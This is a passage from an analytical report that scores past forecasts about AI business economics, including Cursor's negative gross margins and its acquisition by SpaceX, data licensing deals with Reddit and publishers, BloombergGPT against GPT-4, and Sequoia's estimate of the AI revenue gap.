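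The review also reported weak demand. Only 14% of the median generative AI application's monthly users used it on a given day, compared with 60% to 65% for the best consumer products and 85% for WhatsApp. Andreessen Horowitz's January 2023 essay had already noted that many applications had poor user retention.

Sequoia gave itself too much credit when it counted its prediction of "killer apps" as correct. Its examples were ChatGPT, Character, Midjourney and GitHub Copilot. None came from an independent company that relied on another firm's model, the kind of business most application founders were starting. The first three came from companies that built their own models. Copilot ran on OpenAI's, but Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, owned it.

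Sequoia Capital noticed this pattern but thought it was temporary. It still expected model developers to specialize in research and application companies to specialize in products. In October 2024, its *Generative AI's Act o1* argued that great researchers don't want to learn the details of every job in every industry, so it was "economically rational for them to stop at the API," the interface through which programmers buy direct access to a model.

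The forecast that model developers and application companies would stay separate was wrong. About four months after it was made, Anthropic released its own coding agent, Claude Code, which by 2026 was one of the most important products in the industry. OpenAI sells a rival called Codex. Cursor, an application company, also began training its own models.

In its 2024 essay, Sequoia also called applications the most interesting layer for venture capital. The cloud and mobile transitions had each produced about 20 application companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, and Sequoia suspected that AI would do the same. It gave no deadline, and the cloud transition took around two decades, so imposing a deadline of December 2026 would change the prediction. It therefore remains open.

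### Two early applications

Jasper, which sold a tool for writing marketing copy, was one of the few stand-alone applications in Sequoia's 2022 essay. Investors valued it at $1.5 billion that October. ChatGPT came out six weeks later and could do much of the same writing for free. Jasper laid off staff the following summer and shifted to selling marketing software to large companies.

In *The Race to Capture Value* (August 2023), Lauten and George of Andreessen Horowitz cited marketing copy as an example of an "indefensible" use of AI. Jasper's trouble could have come from ChatGPT or from the many rival copywriting tools, and either cause fits the wrapper argument. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed because Jasper is a private company and doesn't publish its gross margin.

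Sierra, which makes AI customer service agents, said in November 2025 that its annualized revenue had passed $100 million, less than two years after its public launch. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, had announced the same milestone that August. Their growth shows demand, but neither company publishes accounts that would show whether it is profitable.

Sierra's pricing may help it keep more of its revenue when model prices fall. According to Sequoia's 2024 essay, Sierra charges for each customer problem it resolves, whereas most software companies charge for each employee who uses the product. Suppose Sierra charged $1 per resolved problem and paid $0.30 for the model. If the model's price fell by 60%, the cost would drop to $0.12 and Sierra's gross margin would rise from 70% to 88%. Sierra would keep that gain until a rival charged less for the same work.

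### How Cursor's revenue reached its supplier

Cursor, a program for writing software with AI, relied heavily on Anthropic's models. Tech Trenches' *The $50 Billion Utility* reports an estimate by the investment firm Foundamental that in mid-2025 Cursor was earning $500 million a year while paying Anthropic $650 million. By that estimate, Cursor paid Anthropic $130 for every $100 it received from customers, a gross margin of −30% before engineers' salaries. Doubling sales on those terms would have raised the annual shortfall from $150 million to $300 million. Andreessen Horowitz estimated in 2023 that a typical application company spent $20 to $40 of every $100 in revenue on models.

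The estimate comes from outside the company, but Anthropic's draft prospectus makes it plausible. The draft lists two unnamed customers that each provided 12% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or about $552 million. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese report on the draft, says some investors believed the two were Cursor and GitHub Copilot. This identification is a guess, though the amounts fit the estimate.

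*AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路* (鲍) reports a Cursor employee's claim that the company once supplied 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. This is hard to believe. Anthropic took in $400 million in 2024, according to *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026). Forty percent of that is $160 million, but Cursor's own revenue was running at only about $100 million a year at the end of 2024. The employee may have been describing a short period or just one part of Anthropic's sales.

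The table collects the available estimates of Cursor's margin. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Period | Annualized revenue | Gross margin | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year or more of reselling models | – | Slightly positive | Ding |
| Mid-2025 | $0.5 billion | −30% | Foundamental, in Tech Trenches |
| Quarter to January 2026 | About $1.2 billion at the end of 2025 | −23% | The Information; Sacra for revenue |
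| April 2026 | – | Slightly positive | Sacra |
| May 2026 | $4 billion | – | Sacra |

The −23% figure comes from The Information, a technology news site. With annual revenue of $1.2 billion, Cursor would have taken in about $300 million in a quarter and spent about $370 million serving customers. Newcomer, a newsletter about start-ups, reported in 2025 that costs varied widely between types of customers and that the overall margin changed from week to week. By spring 2026, according to devtake, sales to businesses had become profitable, but individual developers still cost more to serve than they paid.

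Falling model prices don't automatically solve this problem. Suppose the price of a token drops by 80% but a new coding agent uses ten times as many tokens for each task. The company selling the application then pays twice as much per task, and if customers pay a fixed subscription, its revenue stays the same.

The Information found that some start-ups record part of their inference costs as marketing, which makes their gross margins look healthier than they are. A company with $100 of revenue and $90 of inference costs has a gross margin of 10%. Moving $40 of those costs into the marketing budget raises the margin to 50%, even though the company still spends the same amount.

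### When the supplier became a competitor

Ding argues in *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption* that Cursor made a small gross profit for at least its first year of reselling models. In his account, its margin turned negative after Anthropic began selling Claude Code for less than it charged other companies for the same amount of model use.

A hypothetical example shows why Anthropic's subscription price is so hard for Cursor to match. A programmer uses tokens that cost Anthropic $20 to produce but would cost Cursor $50 to buy. If both companies charge $30 for a subscription, Anthropic makes $10 on Claude Code and Cursor loses $20.

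Anthropic makes less by selling to the direct customer at the lower price than the $30 it would have made by selling the tokens to Cursor. The lower price makes sense if Anthropic expects the direct customer to buy more later, or fears that Cursor will send the work to another developer's model.

Cursor's managers apparently didn't expect Claude Code to become a threat. According to 鲍, Anthropic executives had privately told them it was more of a research project than a major commercial effort. By February 2026, Claude Code's annualized revenue was $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's, and many developers were saying online that they had cancelled their Cursor subscriptions. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) put Claude Code's share of business spending on AI coding at 54%.

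Cursor went on sale about two years before Claude Code, and by the time Claude Code launched, Cursor had a great deal of data about how programmers worked. That makes it a fair test of Sequoia's flywheel, and Cursor lost its lead despite the head start.

A supplier can also refuse to sell, so a company that can't replace its supplier has little bargaining power, however many customers it has. Anthropic had earlier cut off another coding start-up, Windsurf, while that company was in takeover talks, which reportedly alarmed Cursor's leaders.

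Meanwhile, Cursor's supplier Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.28 billion, Kahn reported. That leaves 85% of revenue, which confirms that the 85% margin discussed earlier excludes the computing used for research. Anthropic's cost of serving customers had grown by 135% in a year and its revenue by about 1,300%. These figures cover the whole company, so they don't show the profit on Cursor's purchases, but Anthropic clearly had more room to cut prices than Cursor did.

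### Did owning the choice of model help?

Cursor tried to become less dependent on other firms' models. In January 2026 its chief executive, Michael Truell, called an urgent meeting and told staff that the company had to build its own model. The resulting family of models, Composer, started from Moonshot's open model Kimi. Cursor had presented Composer as its own, but Tech Trenches reports that a developer found the name Kimi K2.5 in the software's output that March. Cursor said that more than 85% of the work behind a later version, Composer 2.5, was its own.

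Cursor's gross margin had turned slightly positive by April, which Sacra credits to Composer and to sending requests to cheaper models. This is the best evidence that applications gain by choosing among models. It also shows a benefit of open models that revenue shares don't measure. Moonshot may have earned little from Cursor, but its free model let Cursor stop paying Anthropic for some of the work.

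Large customers can make the same choice themselves. In May 2026, Anthropic's models did 57% of the coding work of several hundred engineers at Rippling, which makes personnel software, and OpenAI's did 16%. By October OpenAI's models were doing most of it, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity*, which attributes the change to lower prices. PitchBook had argued that Claude Code was too deeply embedded in customers' systems for a better rival model to displace it. Rippling is only one company, but its switch is evidence against that argument.

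It isn't clear that an application company gained anything from Rippling's switch, because a customer can replace Claude Code with Codex without using a tool like Cursor. A tool like Cursor can also become a commodity. In *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that Cursor's price increases were driving companies to Claude Code, while others avoided both products by using free, open-source "harnesses." A harness is the software that gives a model its files, tools and instructions and carries out its commands. Some companies cut their AI coding bills this way, by 97% in the best case.

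Cursor had little freedom to raise prices, because customers could switch to alternatives from its own supplier or from volunteers. But if it kept prices down, heavy users could cost it more than they paid.

### Cursor's sale to SpaceX

SpaceX became a model developer in February 2026 by acquiring xAI, the maker of the Grok models. In April it agreed to supply Cursor with computing power and obtained the right to buy the company for $60 billion. If it decided not to buy, it would pay $10 billion. According to *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026), SpaceX signed a binding agreement in June, days after its own record share offering. The takeover closed on 14 August.

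Cursor's owners received SpaceX shares, equal to about 3% of the company, and almost no cash. Nordqvist (2026), in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, calculated that the price was about 23 times Cursor's $2.6 billion of annualized sales to businesses. The price was 15 times Sacra's figure of $4 billion, which includes individual subscribers. The two figures are compatible, since Sacra estimates that large companies provided about 60% of the total.

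A forecast that Cursor would make its investors rich was right. It remains unproven whether the company captured value from AI by keeping a profit, because the sale price reflects what SpaceX hoped to earn. Cursor had $2.7 billion in cash and similar holdings at the end of January, so it did not sell because it had run out of money. However, it lacked the computing power to train larger models, and SpaceX had plenty.

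SpaceX wanted Cursor's data as well as its customers. It argued in its prospectus that a tool programmers use all day could supply detailed data for improving models, and Elon Musk said that Grok had already improved after training on Cursor's data. Sequoia's flywheel therefore had some value, because the data was useful to a company with enough computing power to exploit it, but it hadn't protected Cursor as an independent business.

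Critics of wrappers had expected model developers to absorb companies like Cursor by copying their products. Anthropic did copy much of Cursor's product, but another developer, SpaceX, then bought the company for $60 billion. Cursor may also lose its neutrality among models after the sale. SpaceX has not disclosed whether Cursor's customers will keep the same access to models from SpaceX's competitors, and Cursor would lose much of its usefulness if it favored Grok.

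### Established software companies

Optimists predicted that companies such as Salesforce and Adobe would win through distribution, because they already had the customers and could rent the same models as any start-up. Lauten and George tested this idea against the previous big change in business software, the move from programs installed on a company's own machines to services delivered over the internet.

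Lauten and George examined 262 listed software companies, whose combined annual revenue rose from $99 billion in 2003 to $587 billion two decades later. The established companies more than tripled their revenue to $323 billion, even though newcomers took 45% of the market. Newcomers captured about half of the revenue in applications and 40% in infrastructure. Lauten and George concluded that such technological changes usually enlarge the market for both groups, and they expected AI to do the same.

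The sample includes only listed companies, so it leaves out start-ups that failed before going public and makes both sides look more successful than they were. Large software companies responded faster this time. Siebel took more than three years to answer Salesforce with an internet version of its product, whereas most large software companies released generative AI features within months of ChatGPT's release. Lauten and George weren't impressed by those features, many of which only added a chat window to an old product.

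Sequoia started with a similar view. When its own investors asked in 2024 whether AI would destroy the cloud software companies in its portfolio, it first said no. By October it was "no longer so sure," because few makers of installed software had managed the move to the internet, and a company built around AI might differ from its predecessors just as deeply. This is an honest statement of doubt, but it can't be scored as a prediction because no outcome would contradict it.

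Revenue so far supports the optimists. Salesforce's revenue rose by about 10% to $41.5 billion in the financial year to January 2026, and Adobe's rose by 11% to $23.8 billion in the year to November 2025. Both were well above their 2023 levels. Start-ups grew too, so by this measure Lauten and George's forecast that established companies and start-ups would both gain is right. A forecast of continued growth would also have been right.

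In early February 2026, however, investors sold heavily out of software and data companies after Anthropic released additions to its Claude Cowork agent for legal, sales and other office work. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, lost more than a tenth of its value in a day. No company can lose that share of its customers in a day, so the fall reflected a change in investors' expectations.

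A small cut in expected growth can cause a large fall in a company's share price. Suppose a software company will make $100 million next year and investors require a 10% annual return. If they expect profit to grow by 5% a year forever, the company is worth $100 million divided by 5% (the required return minus the growth rate), or $2 billion. If they lower the expected growth to 2%, the divisor rises to 8% and the value drops to $1.25 billion. The shares can therefore lose 37.5% of their value even if no customers have left yet.

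Investors may still be right, because damage to a software company can take years to show up in its accounts. Many customers can't leave until contracts lasting several years end. A company can also lose revenue without losing customers. If a client replaces 400 of its 1,000 support workers with an AI agent, it needs 400 fewer software subscriptions at its next renewal. The most informative figure would be how much last year's customers spend this year, including those who left. A forecast that AI will destroy these companies should name a level for that figure and a date, because a fall in the share price shows only that other people have made the same forecast.

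### Scored claims

*AI Coding Startups Like Cursor Have Gotten Too Rich*, by Ramaswamy, warned that high costs and tough competition "may mean weak profits" for coding start-ups. Cursor's negative margins fit the warning well, but it can't count as a correct prediction because "may" also allowed for strong profits.

| Who | Date | Claim | Test | Verdict | Kind of reasoning | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
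| Sequoia Capital | September 2022 | Data from users will give the best applications a lasting advantage | Leading applications with more user data hold off new rivals until December 2026 | Wrong: Cursor's data had value but didn't protect its lead | Economic theory | Invests in AI applications |
| Sequoia Capital | September 2022 | The best generative AI companies will be durable | None, because survival defines "the best" | Too vague | Historical analogy | Invests in AI applications |
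| Lauten and George | August 2023 | Both established software companies and start-ups will gain from AI | Both groups have higher revenue than in 2023 | Right, on accounts up to early 2026 | Historical analogy | Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, including Cursor |
| Sequoia Capital | September 2023; fuller reason in October 2024 | Model developers and application companies will separate | Leading developers leave most major applications to others by December 2026 | Wrong | Economic theory | Invests in AI applications |
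| Sequoia Capital | October 2024 | AI will produce about 20 application companies with over $1 billion in revenue | A count of such companies once the transition is as old as the cloud's was | Still open | Historical analogy | Invests in AI applications |
| Sequoia Capital | October 2024 | Established software companies may not be safe after all | None, because the claim allows either outcome | Too vague | Historical analogy | Owns shares in cloud companies and their challengers |
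| Ramaswamy | 2025 or 2026 | Coding start-ups may have weak profits | None, because of "may" | Too vague, though Cursor's margins fit | Economic theory | None identified |
| PitchBook | 2026 | Claude Code is too embedded for a better rival model to dislodge it | Claude Code keeps most of its large customers' coding work until mid-2028 | Still open; Rippling's switch counts against it | Economic theory | Sells research to investors |

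## Did the owners of data gain bargaining power?

A few large owners of data gained bargaining power, but most did not. AI developers now pay Reddit and several news publishers for content, yet the regular payments of known size add up to about 0.2% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue.

People who called data a moat could mean that developers would pay large sums for published text and images, that companies with private data would build better models, or that developers without unique data would fail. In one of the boldest versions, Chamath Palihapitiya said that models would become commodities, so "the hunt for proprietary data actually becomes the hunt that matters." The quote comes from an undated podcast episode and appears on the website All-In Predictions, which rates the prediction as right, mainly because executives and consultants now describe private data as a moat. Some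 of them sell data services, so payments are better evidence than their opinions. In the dated version of his forecast, from February 2024, Palihapitiya expected the money to go to hardware suppliers and owners of private data.

### What developers have paid

Reddit is the best-documented seller of data. Its licenses with OpenAI and Google are worth hundreds of millions of dollars in total, according to *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (The Straits Times, 2026). Reddit doesn't report license fees separately but includes them in "other revenue," which was $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $847 million from advertising (Rijo, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, 2026).

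News publishers disclose less about their AI deals. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that its owner, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI, partly as credits for OpenAI's products. The Journal later reported that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year.

| Recipient | Known or reported amount | What is undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
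| Reddit | About $165 million of other revenue in the year to September 2026 | How much comes from data licenses |
| News Corp | About $50 million a year from OpenAI | The split between cash and credits |
| New York Times | $20 million to $25 million a year from Amazon | How much pays for training |
| Book authors and publishers | $1.5 billion, once, from Anthropic | The cost of lawsuits by those who rejected the settlement |

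The first three rows add up to about $240 million a year, while OpenAI and Anthropic have a combined run-rate revenue of more than $120 billion. The total is incomplete because many publishers keep their terms secret, but even if the true figure were ten times as high, it would be about 2% of the two companies' revenue. Anthropic spent about 40 times the known annual total on computing in one quarter.

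Reddit's shares fell 21% on 31 July 2026, their largest one-day drop, after the company reported strong advertising growth but no new data deals. Steve Huffman, its chief executive, told investors that data licensing was "an expanding marketplace" that went beyond Google and OpenAI. Reddit's "other" revenue then grew 35% in the third quarter, up from 24% in the second, which gives his claim some support. But Huffman didn't name any new buyers, and one quarter's growth could have come from existing contracts.

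### What the Anthropic settlement paid for

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors is the largest known payment to data owners, but it gives them less bargaining power than its size suggests. The authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for training Claude on pirated copies of their books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, which doesn't require permission, but that Anthropic had broken the law by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library." Anthropic faced a trial over the piracy and potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

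Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books in July 2026. It covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have claimed 91% of them, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The settlement equaled about a third of Anthropic's revenue for 2025, the year the company agreed to it. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in that much revenue every eight days.

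Anthropic paid authors a large sum for the way it had obtained their books, but the authors gained no right to charge for future training. Alsup also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought, so under his ruling a developer could get the same text for the price of a copy. If a copy costs $30, that is 1% of what the settlement paid per book.

Other judges have been more favorable to copyright owners. Vince Chhabria, also in San Francisco, ruled for Meta in a similar case in June 2025, but only because the authors had presented too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. He thought that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. In February 2025, a federal court in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool, and Ross appealed. None of these trial-court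 rulings binds other judges, and the authors' case against Anthropic was one of dozens. If a higher court decides that training requires permission, the price of data could rise considerably.

### Why most owners can't charge much

A developer will pay at most what it would lose by going without the data, and close substitutes reduce that loss. Suppose two publishers have similar news archives. Either archive would add $10 million to a developer's profit, but having both would add only $11 million. Each publisher can then charge only about $1 million, because the developer could use the other archive instead. If the publishers negotiated together, they could ask for up to $11 million.

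This explains how text can be essential to AI while most of the text's owners earn little from it. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument in an April 2024 discussion with Ben Horowitz, his partner at Andreessen Horowitz, transcribed by Podchaser. He called most companies' belief in the value of their private data "cope," internet slang for a comforting excuse, because there is so much more information online. He also pointed out that there was no large market for data, and argued that companies would be trading it at high prices if it were as valuable as people thought.

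The lack of a market is not conclusive. A company may refuse to sell its best data because a buyer could use it to compete, or because the data is about customers who expect privacy. Buyers also have trouble judging data before they see it, and may not need to pay for it afterward.

Horowitz partly disagreed with Andreessen. He thought almost every company could improve its business with its own data, but almost none could sell it. An insurer, for example, can use its customers' blood test results and smoking status to study how long people with a particular profile live. Public death statistics don't contain that detail. a16z's page for the episode, *The State of AI with Marc & Ben* (2024), summarizes their shared view that data is "overrated as a sellable asset." The payments so far support this view. But a16z owns shares in OpenAI, which benefits if data stays cheap.

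An owner also needs to be able to refuse access. Copyright gives owners that right only if courts decide that training requires permission. Technical barriers can help, but a complete block would also lose Reddit the visitors that search engines send it. In the third quarter of 2026, its visits from search fell "meaningfully," and the company warned that daily users could drop by a low double-digit percentage in the next quarter if the decline continued. Revenue should fall by less, because people who log in and use the app provide more than 80% of what Reddit earns from its audience. But even a 6% fall in advertising revenue would be more than Reddit earns from everything else.

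Reddit is therefore negotiating for more than fees. Its executives want chatbots to cite Reddit posts when they use them and to send people to the site. Those visits could be worth more to Reddit than a license, but their value depends on how the AI company designs its product.

Owners who keep producing new data have more bargaining power than owners of an archive. Once a developer has lawfully obtained a collection of old novels, it may never need to buy them again. A developer that wants opinions on a phone released last week needs new posts, and Reddit can stop supplying them when a contract ends. An owner of new data can therefore negotiate repeatedly, but only if it can prevent developers from getting the same facts elsewhere.

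### BloombergGPT as a test of private data

A company with unusual data can also try to build a better model itself. Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, made one of the clearest attempts. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters. The researchers combined 363 billion tokens of financial documents with 345 billion tokens of general text, and trained the model on 569 billion of those tokens. They justified the project partly by claiming that "general models cannot replace" specialized ones.

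The model outperformed earlier general models of similar size on financial tasks. GPT-4 came out the same month, and *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) later compared the two. The table shows their scores out of 100 on the tasks for which both had results.

| Task | Worked examples given to each model | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
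|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial news | 5 | 51 | 86 |
| Judging the tone of news and short posts | 5 | 75 | 88 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 5 | 82 | 86 |
| Answering linked questions about financial reports | 0 | 43 | 76 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 20 | 61 | 57 |

GPT-4 outperformed BloombergGPT in four of the five comparisons without special training in finance. Its lead was largest on judging tone in financial news, followed by questions that required calculation. BloombergGPT did better only at finding names, where an older and smaller general model matched it. The tests were public, so GPT-4 may have seen some of the answers during training, but that is unlikely to explain all of its lead.

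GPT-4 also cost much more to develop than BloombergGPT, which *FinGPT* (2023) estimated cost $2.67 million to train. The comparison shows that financial data couldn't make up for a large difference in general ability, which is what matters to a company deciding whether to build a model or rent one. The data may still have been useful, since a GPT-4 trained on Bloomberg's documents might have done even better.

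Very little of BloombergGPT's training data was private, so the experiment may have barely tested the value of private data. Web pages made up 82% of the financial collection, and Bloomberg's own writing made up only 0.7% of the whole training set. Bloomberg had been collecting financial documents for forty years, but its own writing came to only 5 billion tokens. Most companies have far less text, which supports Andreessen's point about volume.

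Smaller models did better when they had the right data for one narrow job. BERT, a smaller model trained on labeled examples of the headline task, scored 95, nine points above GPT-4. A company with thousands of correctly labeled insurance claims might get a similar benefit. That would help it process claims, but the resulting model couldn't compete with GPT-4 for other customers.

### Specialized models in 2025 and 2026

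Later studies in finance mostly favor general models. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 models could use almost 46,000 quarterly company reports to predict which shares would do best after each filing. The finance models had an advantage as a group on the day investors could first react, but not a reliable one on the next day. General models from the Qwen family produced the best individual results.

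*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested models on finding errors in financial documents. Dianjin-R1-7B, a finance model, scored 15.8%, better than the general model its developers had started from. But Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of about the same size, scored 40.0%. According to *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025), specialized models often become obsolete soon after a new generation of general models appears.

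One exception is the 32-billion-parameter finance model in *FEVO* (2025), which beat the much larger GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on most financial tests. Its developers started from a strong recent model, so it combined general ability with specialized data. According to *InvestPhilBench* (2026), specialized training brings large gains on simple financial tasks, such as classifying text, but doesn't close the gap with frontier models on complex reasoning.

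The medical evidence is more divided. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) asked American doctors to compare answers without knowing which tool had produced them. The doctors rated OpenEvidence, a specialized tool, as more accurate and useful than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which three general models outperformed two specialized clinical tools.

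The source of the questions may explain some of the disagreement. The study that favored OpenEvidence used questions from OpenEvidence's own users, and an earlier study that favored general models used questions from an organization's ChatGPT users. People tend to ask a tool the kinds of questions it handles well, so each study may have favored the tool whose users supplied the questions.

A comparison of models on wound images avoids that problem. In *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026), ChatGPT scored 72.5% and Claude 62.1%, ahead of the specialized medical models. Google built MedGemma by giving its general Gemma model extra medical training, yet neither version of MedGemma beat the ordinary Gemma 3. Extra training can help with other kinds of image. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialized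 models often did better on the types of scan they had trained on, while general models still did well on rarer types.

The forecast that private data would produce better models is therefore wrong as a general rule, though it holds for some narrow tasks. Most of the specialized models in these studies were trained on material that other developers could also collect, which leaves an important gap in the evidence. A bank's confidential records might be more useful, but a bank that benefited from them would have little reason to publish the results.

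### Gavin Baker's four survivors

The investor Gavin Baker applied the data argument to model developers. On 4 November 2023, Baker (2023) wrote that models without good private data and extensive reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) were "likely the fastest depreciating assets in human history." RLHF trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Baker credited the line to another investor, Eric Vishria.

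Jason Calacanis dropped both conditions when he repeated the line on the All-In Podcast. Baker changed them in a September 2025 interview, posted as *美國頂級投資人Gavin Baker* (2026), where he remembered them as unique data and "internet scale distribution," meaning access to a huge number of users. The original version is hard to score because nobody can say how much private data or feedback is enough. All models lose value quickly, including those from companies with plenty of both.

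Baker also gave a list, which is much easier to check. He expected only four models to have lasting value, according to the full text saved by Readwise:

- **ChatGPT**, because of Microsoft's data and its access to companies' internal documents
- **Gemini**, because of Google's data, such as YouTube transcripts and Gmail
- **Grok**, because of posts on X and visual data from Tesla's cars
- **Llama**, because Meta could collect feedback through Instagram and WhatsApp

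He called Anthropic a "Crown Prince" at best. Three years later, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion, and Meta had replaced Llama with Muse as its leading model. ChatGPT and Gemini remained strong. Grok's record is harder to judge, but SpaceX bought Cursor partly for its data, so X posts and Tesla video evidently hadn't provided all the data Grok needed.

Baker's claim that only four would last is wrong because he left out Anthropic, one of the two most successful model developers. He has acknowledged its success, saying in The Transcript Desk's *Gavin Baker on Orbital Compute, TSMC, and Frontier Models* that nothing like Anthropic's growth in one month of 2026 had ever happened in the history of capitalism.

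In the 2025 interview, Baker explained why he had changed his mind. Developers train reasoning models partly on problems with answers that a computer can check, and he argued that this had given them the kind of data flywheel that Sequoia had predicted for applications. On this view, a developer that starts with no unique data can create its own by being popular. That fits Anthropic's success in coding, but it also makes the original claim harder to disprove, because any developer that succeeds will end up with unique data.

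### Data made to order

Developers also commission new data. A company might hire doctors to work through difficult cases, write down each step and list what a good answer must include. The developer trains its model on this material. Surge AI, Mercor and Scale AI sell such work. Surge took in more than $1 billion in 2024 and Scale about $870 million, according to press reports from 2025. Surge's 2024 revenue was about six times Reddit's other revenue for the year to September 2026.

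Revenue overstates the difference, because these firms have to pay the people who do the work, while Reddit spends very little to supply existing posts. If we assume for illustration that Surge kept 35% of its revenue after paying workers, it would have had about $350 million left, still about twice Reddit's $165 million.

Data producers have an advantage over archive owners in negotiations because they can supply exactly what a model lacks, while an archive contains only what people happened to write. But their profits may not last, because rivals can recruit the same doctors and programmers. Customers can also leave quickly. When Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their business with Scale because they didn't want to share their plans with a competitor's partner.

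Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder, came closest to predicting this market. In September 2024, he said in *Unlocking AI's Future* (George and Wang, 2024) that developers had used up the easily available public data and that "data production" would be a hallmark of the next phase. His reason was that models were bad at using several tools in a row, for example to look something up, write a program and draw a chart, and the internet contained almost no records of people doing this. He was right, but he was already selling such data, so he was partly describing demand he saw from his customers.

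In the April 2024 discussion, Andreessen also mentioned that some leading developers were paying to create new data. *‘We’re running out of human knowledge’ to train AI* (Berger, 2024) reported that Andreessen expected the shortage to cause a hiring boom. Palihapitiya and Baker also believed that useful data was scarce, but they expected the companies that already had it to benefit. They didn't discuss how easily developers could pay someone to make more.

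### Scored claims

The table includes Bloomberg's claim about ability because it was the commercial reason for building the model. Azoulay and colleagues listed non-public data among several assets that could protect developers, but they didn't predict how much the data's owners would earn.

| Who | Date | Claim | Test | Verdict | Kind of reasoning | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
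| Wu and colleagues | March 2023 | General models can't replace specialized ones in finance | No general model beats BloombergGPT on most shared tasks by December 2026 | Wrong | Scarce input | Most worked for Bloomberg, which sells financial data |
| Gavin Baker | November 2023 | Models without private data and extensive human feedback lose value fastest | None, because nobody can say how much of either is enough | Too vague | Scarce input | Technology investor; no specific stake identified |
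| Gavin Baker | November 2023 | Only ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Llama are likely to have lasting value | No other developer has a leading model business in December 2026 | Wrong | Scarce input | Had invested in Tesla, whose data he expected to help Grok |
| Chamath Palihapitiya | February 2024 | Owners of private data will get much of the money from AI | Their income from AI exceeds that of closed model developers by December 2026 | Wrong for 2026; too vague for a mature market | Scarce input | Technology investor; no specific stake in data identified |
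| Ben Horowitz | April 2024 | Almost no company has data it could simply sell | Large license fees remain limited to a few owners in December 2026 | Right, on disclosed deals | Economic theory | His firm invests in OpenAI, which buys data |
| Alexandr Wang | September 2024 | Producing new data will be a hallmark of AI's next phase | Data producers earn more than the known total from licenses by December 2026 | Right, on revenue reports up to 2025 | Scarce input | Founder of Scale AI, which sells such data |
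| Steve Huffman | July 2026 | The market for data licenses is expanding beyond Google and OpenAI | Reddit announces a major license with another AI developer by July 2028 | Still open | Trend extrapolation | Chief executive of Reddit |

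## How close were the revenue forecasts?

Some revenue forecasts were too low and others were too high. Anthropic grew faster in 2026 than it had told investors to expect, while OpenAI was nearly 20% behind its own fourth-quarter target at the end of November. No large technology company came near the $100 billion of AI revenue that one prominent forecaster expected by mid-2026. Skeptics correctly predicted that OpenAI would keep losing money, but one of the best-known skeptics was wrong about Anthropic's cash flow.

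### From Nvidia's sales to the revenue that would justify them

The most widely cited calculation in this debate starts with chips. David Cahn, a partner at Sequoia Capital, published it in September 2023. Cahn, in *AI’s $200B Question*, assumed that Nvidia would be selling AI chips at a pace of $50 billion a year by the end of 2023. He added another dollar of energy costs for each dollar of chips, which brought the total to $100 billion. The companies using the chips also needed to make money. If they kept a gross margin of 50%, costs would be half of revenue, so they would need $200 billion of revenue:

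Revenue needed = Nvidia's sales × 2 ÷ (1 − 0.5)

Cahn then assumed revenue of $10 billion each for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple, and $5 billion each for six other companies, including Oracle and Tesla. With OpenAI's reported $1 billion, that makes $71 billion. He called these "dummy assumptions" and thought they were extremely generous, but they still left a gap of more than $125 billion.

In June 2024 he repeated the calculation in *AI's $600B Question*, published by Sequoia. The revenue needed had tripled to $600 billion, and the gap had grown to $500 billion. The $600 billion figure implies Nvidia sales of $150 billion a year. The last column below applies his method to Nvidia's data center sales for the quarter to October 2026, multiplied by four. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

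| Step | September 2023 | June 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's sales, per year | 50 | 150 | 430 |
| Full cost of the data centers | 100 | 300 | 861 |
| Revenue needed | 200 | 600 | 1,722 |
| Reported revenue of leading model developers | 1 | 3.4 | 131 |
| Share of the need covered | 0.5% | 0.6% | 8% |

The bottom rows count only OpenAI in the first two columns, and OpenAI and Anthropic in the third. Adding the AI revenue of Microsoft or Amazon would count some money twice, because OpenAI and Anthropic are among their largest customers. The gap in dollars is about eight times as large as in 2023, but the share covered has risen about fifteenfold, so whether the problem is getting worse or better depends on which measure is used.

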